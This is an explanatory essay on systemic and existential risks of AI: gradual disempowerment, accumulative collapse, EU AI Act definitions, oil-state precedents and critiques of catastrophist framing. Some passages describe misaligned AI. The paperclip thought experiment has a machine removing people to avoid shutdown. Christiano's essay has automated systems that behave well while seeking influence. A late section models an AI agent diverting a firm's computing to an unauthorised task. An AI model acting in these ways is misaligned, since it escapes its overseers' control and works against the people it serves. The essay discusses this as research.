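# Systemic risks of advanced AI to society, and critiques of catastrophist framings

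## What systemic risk means and what the dispute is about

Systemic risk is the risk that harm spreads through the links between the parts of a system until the whole system fails. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises, and more recently some researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI could damage the courts, universities, markets, media and governments that society depends on, even if no single AI system does anything dramatic. Some of them think the damage could end in human extinction or something close to it. Others find such claims overstated, or worry that they draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. These critics often object to what can be called a catastrophist framing, a way of presenting AI that puts collapse or extinction at the centre.

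Much of the argument concerns institutions, a word used here more narrowly than in everyday speech to mean the shared rules, roles and norms that govern a field of activity, such as law or education. An organisation is a particular body that works within those rules, such as a university. The practice of examining students and certifying what they know belongs to an institution. One university's bankruptcy need not make degrees less meaningful. But if employers stopped believing that a degree shows anything, the institution would have failed even if every university stayed open and solvent, and counting closures would not reveal the failure.

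### From bank runs to AI

A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw on any day and lends most of the money out for years, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Normally it does not have to. But if enough depositors fear that the others will withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, and even a sound bank can fail. To raise cash, the bank sells assets quickly and cheaply. This lowers the value of similar assets at other banks, so their depositors have reason to worry too. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the history of systemic risk in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, including the 1930s, when local failures set off cascades across the whole financial system.

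Such a risk is systemic because the failures depend on one another. Suppose ten banks each have a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, these chances multiply, and the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If all ten hold the same asset, and its collapse would make any of them fail, the chance is close to one in a hundred. An inspector who examined each bank separately would find a one in a hundred chance of failure in both cases.

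Hacker and colleagues draw four features of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and complexity science (the study of systems with many interacting parts). The harm reaches a large part of the system and may be irreversible. It is collective, so adding up individual losses understates it. Nobody can fully predict it, because it arises from interactions rather than a single cause.

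The closest AI counterpart to the ten banks is a monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model. If most employers screen job applicants with one language model, a bias in that model affects all of them at once, and an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects cannot rely on another to judge differently. Separate models can also fail together if their makers trained them on similar data. Hacker and colleagues add two other routes to systemic harm. A social media platform can spread a model's harmful output to millions of people, as happened when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on X. A public body can also build a model into its own decisions, as when a police force allocates patrols with software that reproduces past bias.

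The analogy with finance is limited because bank regulators have balance sheets and fairly explicit indicators, while there is no agreed measure of when a legal system or the press has stopped doing its job. Some scholars reviewed by Hacker and colleagues think European lawmakers' use of "systemic risk" for AI reflects precaution under uncertainty more than any identified threat to a system's stability. Others point out that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each model the same systemic risk defensibly and still get incompatible answers.

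### The definition in European law

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act gives systemic risk a fairly narrow legal definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

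Hacker and colleagues think this definition is wrongly based on how capable one component is, whereas research on financial crises concentrates on how components interact. An older model used in thousands of hiring systems could do systemic harm and still fall outside the definition. A model could also stop meeting the definition when a rival overtakes it, even if its use has not changed. The researchers accept that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to put duties on only a few large developers, but they object to making this limit part of what systemic risk means in the Act.

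The law's explanatory preamble is broader. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* gives as examples major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and negative effects on democratic processes and economic security. But the document that tells developers what to do in practice is the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code from July 2025 that firms can follow to show that they comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* starts from five types of risk, the last of them "risks to society as a whole", and then specifies four systemic risks:

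- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Developers must always assess these four risks, according to a summary of the code by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Each developer must also identify other systemic risks for itself, and the chapter lists democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power as examples to draw on. A developer could therefore treat the decline of courts or universities as a systemic risk of its model, but the list of four does not require it to unless something like manipulation causes the decline. The list is narrow partly because of a compromise. According to Hacker and colleagues, there was considerable tension in the negotiations over whether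 to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as discrimination, which are more likely to occur now but make costs harder for developers to calculate.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most systemic failures are far less severe. The world economy recovered from the systemic financial crisis of 2008, for example. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" for the range in between, where roughly a tenth of the world's population is harmed but recovery is still possible. They also classify risks by cause. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something its makers did not want. Systemic risks arise from the way AI fits into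 society and can occur without any single actor intending them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch the machine off, and their bodies contain matter it could use, so the plan that yields the most paperclips involves getting rid of them. This requires no malice, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal.

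A risk is accumulative if it comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer recover. Kasirzadeh's examples are harms that researchers usually classify as ethical issues: false content at scale, manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. A society can survive each of them. But suppose twenty years of fabricated news have left people unwilling to believe official warnings, and power companies and banks have come to rely on software that few of their staff understand. A cyberattack that the country could once have withstood might then bring down electricity, payments and public order together.

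The two routes call for different precautions. Guarding against a decisive event means watching the few most powerful AI systems, while guarding against accumulation means watching the condition of many institutions. Kasirzadeh also thinks the accumulative view can reconcile researchers who study existential risk with those who study present harms, because on that view present harms cause the eventual catastrophe. This seems right, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, almost any set of current problems can look like the start of a collapse, and societies have lived through many such sets of problems without collapsing.

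### How the dispute developed

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than these terms. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, an essay written against the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and the hard-to-measure goals behind them get lost. Police forces, for instance, reduce the number of complaints, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the second half, some automated systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well until a war or disaster makes recovery impossible, then fail together, "with a bang".

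Christiano doubted that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. That is plausible, but it makes the story hard to test. If a slow catastrophe looks like prosperity to the people living through it, the absence of a visible crisis is weak evidence for or against one.

The dispute reached a wide public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it gathered more than 31,000 signatures. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction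 from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Objections came quickly. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called the pause letter fearmongering that steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from the conduct of companies. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on language models as evidence of the risks. That June, the journal Nature argued in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial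 in *Nature and the Machines*.

Governments' international AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but the Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that other problems were more urgent. Researchers, meanwhile, turned to gradual scenarios. The central text, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, even without a sudden leap in capability or a plot by machines. Fear of a decisive event persisted. A September 2025 statement demanding a prohibition on superintelligence has drawn about 134,000 signatures, by the Future of Life Institute's count, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

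Several positions have come out of this history. Some writers expect systemic or existential harm, arriving either quickly or gradually. Some doubt that new technology, markets and science improve human life overall. Others see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will depend on how people adopt and control it. Some hold that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

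People on both sides of this dispute worry about serious harm from AI. Gebru and colleagues firmly reject talk of existential risk, yet their list of real harms includes synthetic media that endanger the "information ecosystem" and the concentration of power in a few hands, both of which are systemic harms as defined above. The Nature editorial warned that an arms race in military AI was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan doubted that the signatories of the May statement thought extinction was close, reasoning that if they did, they should be shutting down their data centres. But the three agreed that AI poses other serious, society-wide risks. Brauner and Chan, on the other side, took extinction seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a magazine article of August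 2023, and argued that work on present problems could help to prevent it. The two sides disagree about how severe the harm could get, how soon, by what route, and what deserves attention first.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Some older arguments rest on judgements of AI that no longer hold. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). But reliability lags behind. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%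 of the factual questions it could not answer correctly.

### Kinds of evidence

For AI to cause systemic harm, it has to change what individuals do, affect enough people, and, through those changes, stop an institution from working. No single kind of evidence covers all three steps.

Theory can show how a harm would follow from stated assumptions and which assumption the conclusion most depends on, but not that the assumptions are true. A detailed story also tends to feel more probable than it is.

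Controlled experiments are best for testing the first link. If researchers give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of a group, and the halves then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool probably caused the difference. But most experiments are short and measure people individually. If students in a trial learn less with a chatbot, we cannot infer what happens to universities, where teachers may change their exams in response.

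Records of deployed systems, such as usage logs, payrolls and output figures, show what people do outside the laboratory and on what scale. They are weaker evidence of causes. If a firm hires fewer junior staff after it adopts AI, interest rates or a fall in demand may explain the drop equally well. Companies also own much of the data and decide what to release.

A case report, such as one about a court that received invented citations, proves that something can happen and often shows how. It is weak evidence of frequency, because journalists and researchers pick striking cases and rarely know how many uneventful ones there were.

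Surveys measure beliefs and reported behaviour, so they suit questions such as how much people trust the press. That trust is itself a belief, and a fall in it is a real change in an institution. Experts' forecasts of extinction may be the best guide available to an event with no precedent, but they are still opinions, and survey results can shift with the wording of the question and with who chose to answer.

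## Theories of a gradual loss of human influence

People influence society by voting, buying, protesting and arguing, but also because society depends on their work. A government that loses the cooperation of its soldiers, nurses and tax collectors soon stops governing. The theory of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, describes what would happen if AI did so much of society's work that governments and firms no longer needed people's cooperation. The theory applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

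### Six claims about societal alignment

The theory turns on societal alignment, the degree to which a social system, such as a market or a state, produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states are at present fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People act on them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also shape them implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
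3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
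6. If several drift at once, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end even to feed and protect themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Coffee is on sale because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit, and nobody had to campaign for it. This kind of influence is implicit control, while boycotting a coffee chain is explicit control. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

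For the same reason, it is hard to test how much implicit control matters. We can only look at places where rulers needed their people less than usual, such as states that rely on oil revenue. The argument's starting point is also vague, because Kulveit and colleagues offer no measure of how well aligned societies are now and say they are not claiming that existing systems are just. A reader who thinks governments already serve mainly the rich could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that disempowerment began long before AI.

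### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI takes over the work, pay shrinks as a share of income. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households then have less to spend relative to other buyers, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Workers also lose the ability to pressure employers by striking, and industries that people refuse to work in on moral grounds can use AI instead.

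Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. Those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy dispute at least the timing of this forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, songs, beliefs and ideologies compete for people's attention, and those that people copy survive. Some spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which has limited the damage. If AI systems write much of what people read, choose what to show them and learn from one another's output, an idea could spread without a thriving human community to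 carry it.

Their example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training material for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. It was mostly people who spread the character, because they found it interesting, so the case shows at most that models can help preserve a piece of culture.

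States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out decisions. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped produce representative government, since rulers who wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to offer schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd or quietly decline to enforce a cruel rule. Automated surveillance, weapons and administration would remove many of the people who can now refuse. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

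### Why people would hand over the work

In this account, humanity loses power without anyone intending it. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments or suppliers, a firm that insists on human approval for each one will fall behind firms that do not. AI capacity can also grow faster than a human workforce, because an engineer takes years to train, while anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained model. Gaps in the law add to this advantage, since employers must pay a minimum wage and social contributions for human workers but have almost no comparable obligations when they use a model.

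The remaining pressure is that people invest less in human skills. A student who expects software to read X-rays has less reason to train as a radiologist, and the resulting shortage of radiologists gives hospitals more reason to buy the software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two versions of this. In what it calls the Junior Loop, expertise declines because firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to learn. In the Codifier's Curse, senior experts help to replace themselves, because their corrections of a model's mistakes in unusual cases become training data for the next model. Experts as a group would gain by keeping this knowledge to themselves, but they work all over the world and have no way to coordinate.

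The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how the handover might unfold in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. The first firms and politicians to adopt AI benefit, which encourages their competitors to follow. People lose control only later. A corporate board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plunges, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the software behind key services well enough to change it.

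Competition pushes firms to remove human oversight only if AI performs better without it. Where an unsupervised system makes expensive mistakes, the firms that keep people in charge should win. The pressure therefore depends on how reliable AI becomes, and it will probably vary a good deal between industries such as advertising and aviation.

### How drift in one system affects the others

The three systems can correct one another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between them can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A correction can also move the problem to another system. If automation leaves most people dependent on state payments, those payments protect them from the market but give the state leverage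 over them. And the same incentives to adopt AI affect companies, governments and individuals at once, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others.

Two papers extend this part of the theory. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern markets and states. In its account, misaligned culture leads to bad politics, then to bad regulation, then to faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper points to social media algorithms, which it says have shifted elections and eroded trust, but it cites only a 2014 essay on algorithms in support. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments might not intervene because politicians respond to visible emergencies. They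 fund relief when an industry collapses but pay no attention to the slow decline of people's role in the economy.

Even if each system makes the others worse, the total damage may be limited. Suppose a loss of 10 units of human influence in the economy causes a loss of 5 in politics, which causes a further loss of 2.5 in the economy, with each later loss half the size of the one before. The losses add up to 20. If each loss causes another nine-tenths its size, the total is 100. For the losses to continue until something outside the process intervenes, each must cause another at least as large. The conclusion that humanity would lose its influence altogether therefore depends on how strong the links between systems are. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the links exist, but they do not estimate their strength.

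### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They live on investments, redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems increasingly decide what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever, yet remain marginal in the states around them.

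In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need, because too few people could afford the goods.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) supports the possibility of an early rise. In its model of a competitive economy, a fall in labour's share of income can raise wages because workers have more capital to work with. It estimates that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examines. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer, though it is still evidence of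 relative disempowerment.

To count as an existential catastrophe, the loss must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that people must have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Spain and Portugal became democracies after decades of dictatorship, so a long period without influence does not show that the loss is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both dictatorships still needed their people to work and obey.

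Part of the disagreement is also about values. Kulveit and colleagues regard even a comfortable relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing while benevolent AI systems run society well. Someone who cares mostly about welfare may not see that as a catastrophe.

### Taxes and representation

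The link between work and political influence is easiest to see in public revenue. In a hypothetical country with 100 units of income and only the taxes below, AI takes over most of the work while total income and tax rates stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 10 |
| Tax on labour at 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Capital income | 40 | 90 |
| Tax on capital at 15% | 6 | 13.5 |
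| Total revenue | 21 | 16 |
| Share of revenue from work | 71% | 16% |

The government could recover its lost revenue by raising the tax on capital to about 20.6%, but taxes on work would then supply only 12% of revenue. Without that tax increase, if AI doubled the country's income, the government would collect 32 units, more than at the start, and taxes on work would supply 16%. So a government can become much richer while depending much less on its workers.

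Real figures are close to the table's starting position. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put labour's share of income in the European Union at 51.9%, with average tax rates of 37.0% on labour and 19.6% on capital. On these numbers, labour supplies about two-thirds of the combined tax revenue from labour and capital. The change they model is far smaller than the one in the table. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, which lowers labour's share by roughly 4.5 percentage points.

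Even then, budget deficits widen by nearly one percentage point of national income while the economy grows by 12%, because income moves to capital, which governments tax more lightly. This assumes that public services such as health care and education grow as people demand more of them. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits shrink by 1.5 points instead. Over the range that Bastani and colleagues study, the fiscal result therefore depends mostly on what governments decide to provide.

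These sums show who pays for the state. The conclusion that people would lose their representation also depends on the premise that governments give people a say largely because they need their taxes, and would take it away if the money came from elsewhere. Pensioners give some reason to doubt this, since they pay little tax on work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and we do not know how governments would treat voters if hardly anyone worked.

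### What oil-rich states show

The closest real-world test of these theories is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use it as their main precedent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "intelligence curse" modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments.

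The evidence is fairly strong for countries that are already autocratic. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully moved from autocracy to democracy. Nearly all of this research is observational, so something other than oil might explain the pattern. But one alternative explanation, that bad governments pump more oil, seems wrong, because companies explore less and extract more slowly in countries with undemocratic institutions and conflict.

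The best-known dissent is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. They attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

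Ross reports mixed findings for countries that are already democratic. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies with good institutions while harming accountability elsewhere. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It puts the state's petroleum revenue into a long-term public investment fund, which *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) offers as a model for sharing the gains from AI.

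The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. It suggests that AI revenue would help existing autocracies last, but it gives much less reason to expect that established democracies would stop representing their citizens. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because oil-rich governments still need people to staff their armies and offices, and a government with advanced AI might not.

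The comparison with oil may also fail. Oil became a political problem when governments captured the profits, but many governments may never capture the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company supplies the AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee and books its profit abroad. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from the company, though a levy on digital services raises more. Such a country would lose revenue from its workers without becoming a rentier state, so its citizens would have more to fear from a weak government than from one that does not depend on their taxes.

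*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes funding public services by taxing the units of text that AI models process, and urges legislators to act before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But by the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, this revenue would itself free governments from relying on their taxpayers. The effect would depend largely on who controls the money, as it does with oil revenue.

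### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's accumulative model ends with the economy and the state breaking down and not recovering, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may keep working smoothly for purposes other than people's own. Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect one another. In the model, a disturbance spreads from one part of the system to others, grows through feedback, and finally pushes the whole system past a threshold. For example, a government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance and then still more surveillance.

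Kasirzadeh illustrates the model with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids and communications.

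An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public so deeply that governments cannot restore order. AI systems make more mistakes in these unfamiliar conditions, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

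Such a story can easily seem more likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had an even chance of developing by 2040, and they were independent, all five would develop about 3% of the time. Kasirzadeh argues that they are not independent, since mass unemployment, for instance, makes people more receptive to manipulation. That raises the figure, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if all five conditions developed, the world would still have to reach the threshold and then fail to recover.

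Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections helped people share research and distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to build better monitoring and test the model in simulations. That is sensible, but the model remains a hypothesis until someone does this work.

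### When separate systems share a fault

Part of the accumulative model is easier to quantify. A society can usually survive the failure of one system if others keep working. Suppose a country relies on four AI systems, for electricity, payments, hospitals and emergency calls, and each fails in 5% of years. If the failures are independent, at least one system fails in about 19% of years, but all four fail in the same year only about 6 times in a million (0.05⁴).

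Now suppose that all four run on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops everything built on it. This monoculture raises the chance that all four fail together to at least 1 in 100, which is 1,600 times higher than before.

The example also shows how a monoculture could arise without anyone being careless. If the shared model had no other faults, each operator would have moved from a system that fails in 5% of years to one that fails in 1%. Each would have made its own service safer, even though their combined choices made a national breakdown far more likely.

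Using different models does not remove the problem if they behave alike. Hacker and colleagues warn of herding in financial markets, where institutions using similarly trained models might all sell at once in a crisis and push prices down further. They also mention groups of autonomous AI agents failing in parallel. How far real models share faults has to be measured. The arithmetic shows only that a small shared risk can matter more than much larger separate ones, not that the breakdown would last. A fault might stop four services for just an afternoon, which would be a serious nuisance, and engineers may well keep older systems in reserve.

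### Jedlička's sociological reply

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the most detailed reply to both theories. Jedlička welcomes the attention that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh pay to politics, culture and the economy, but thinks they still treat technology as the force that drives history and society as merely absorbing its effects, a view sociologists call technological determinism. Jedlička argues that both theories therefore include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm, and leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

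Some of that response comes from how people interpret a technology, because they act on what they believe about it, whether or not the belief is accurate. A false rumour, for example, can start a bank run. If the public blames AI for layoffs, there may be a political reaction even where poor management was the real cause. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would undergo such large changes without reflecting on them.

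People also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. But many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

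Personal relationships with AI could deepen the division. People who grow up with AI companions may become attached to them and defend them. Others may resist AI because they feel it restricts their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička also objects to the assumption that every country follows the same path. Early choices can lock a technology into one form. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped spread the same width in the United States, which had used more than twenty. Today's choices about training data and whether to publish models may last in the same way. Countries also differ in their institutions. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control the deployment of AI and what people say about it.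 Jedlička therefore expects several different futures, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

Jedlička derives from this the idea of a social singularity, a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as the point at which AI begins to improve itself explosively. The social reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not qualify. Because expectation is enough to trigger it, a social singularity could come before the technology that people fear and even prevent it, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating. It could also fail to stop the technology.

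Jedlička does not claim to predict which will happen. Upheavals are hard to foresee, and a government that crushes one may be stronger for decades afterwards. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual theories for years before a sudden revolt interrupts them, and that societies' past success in correcting their mistakes does not guarantee success against a more intelligent AI. These caveats are reasonable, but they make the idea of a social singularity hard to test, because a backlash would support it but the absence of one would not count against it for a long time.

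### What the theorists can answer

Both theories acknowledge balancing forces, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh describes local recoveries on the way to collapse and asks how to detect the point at which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and argue that they would fail. A fairer criticism is that both theories assume the balancing forces would be too weak but do not measure them.

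*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026) presents a formal model of how such a force might work and why it might fall short. In the model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. As it diverts more capacity, useful AI services become scarcer and each additional unit earns more profit. If the agent's goals include the firm's revenue, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing, this gives it a reason to return to useful work. The check weakens when the agent expects a loss that affects everyone, because it then expects less reward from useful work. The check also works partly by reducing firms' demand for labour, so a market can restrain a misaligned agent without protecting workers.

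Kulveit and colleagues can respond to the point about differences between countries by appealing to competition. If some countries limit AI to preserve their citizens' influence and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. The cautious countries would then have to follow or fall behind. This would answer Jedlička if competition between states were severe enough, but European welfare states have kept high taxes and strong labour laws for decades while competing with countries that have neither. Lock-in could support either side, because it may preserve differences between countries but may also make dependence on AI harder to undo.

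Their best answer concerns strikes and revolt. The screenwriters' strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed writers. If AI could write acceptable scripts, the same strike would cost the studios little. Revolutions have often succeeded when soldiers refused to shoot. A government with automated surveillance and weapons might find the organisers before a crowd gathered, or disperse the crowd without soldiers. Jedlička's examples of resistance come from periods when employers and rulers still depended on the people who resisted them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence.

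That answer applies only late in the process, though. Today's employers and governments still need most of their workers, soldiers and officials, so organised resistance could still do them serious harm. Jedlička expects people to anticipate their losses and react early. Kulveit and colleagues fear that growing prosperity will hide the loss of influence until it is too late to react. The screenwriters acted before AI could do most of their work, but they had a well-organised union and faced a specific threat to their pay. It is less clear what would move citizens to defend their influence over the state while their incomes were rising and elections continued.

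## The argument that AI wears down courts, universities and the press

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI that can replace most workers. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), by the Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, argues that AI can ruin a society's institutions much sooner, while people still do most of the work. The paper, published in the UC Law Journal in 2026, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "AI" to mean both chatbots and software that makes predictions or automated decisions, such as facial recognition and content moderation.

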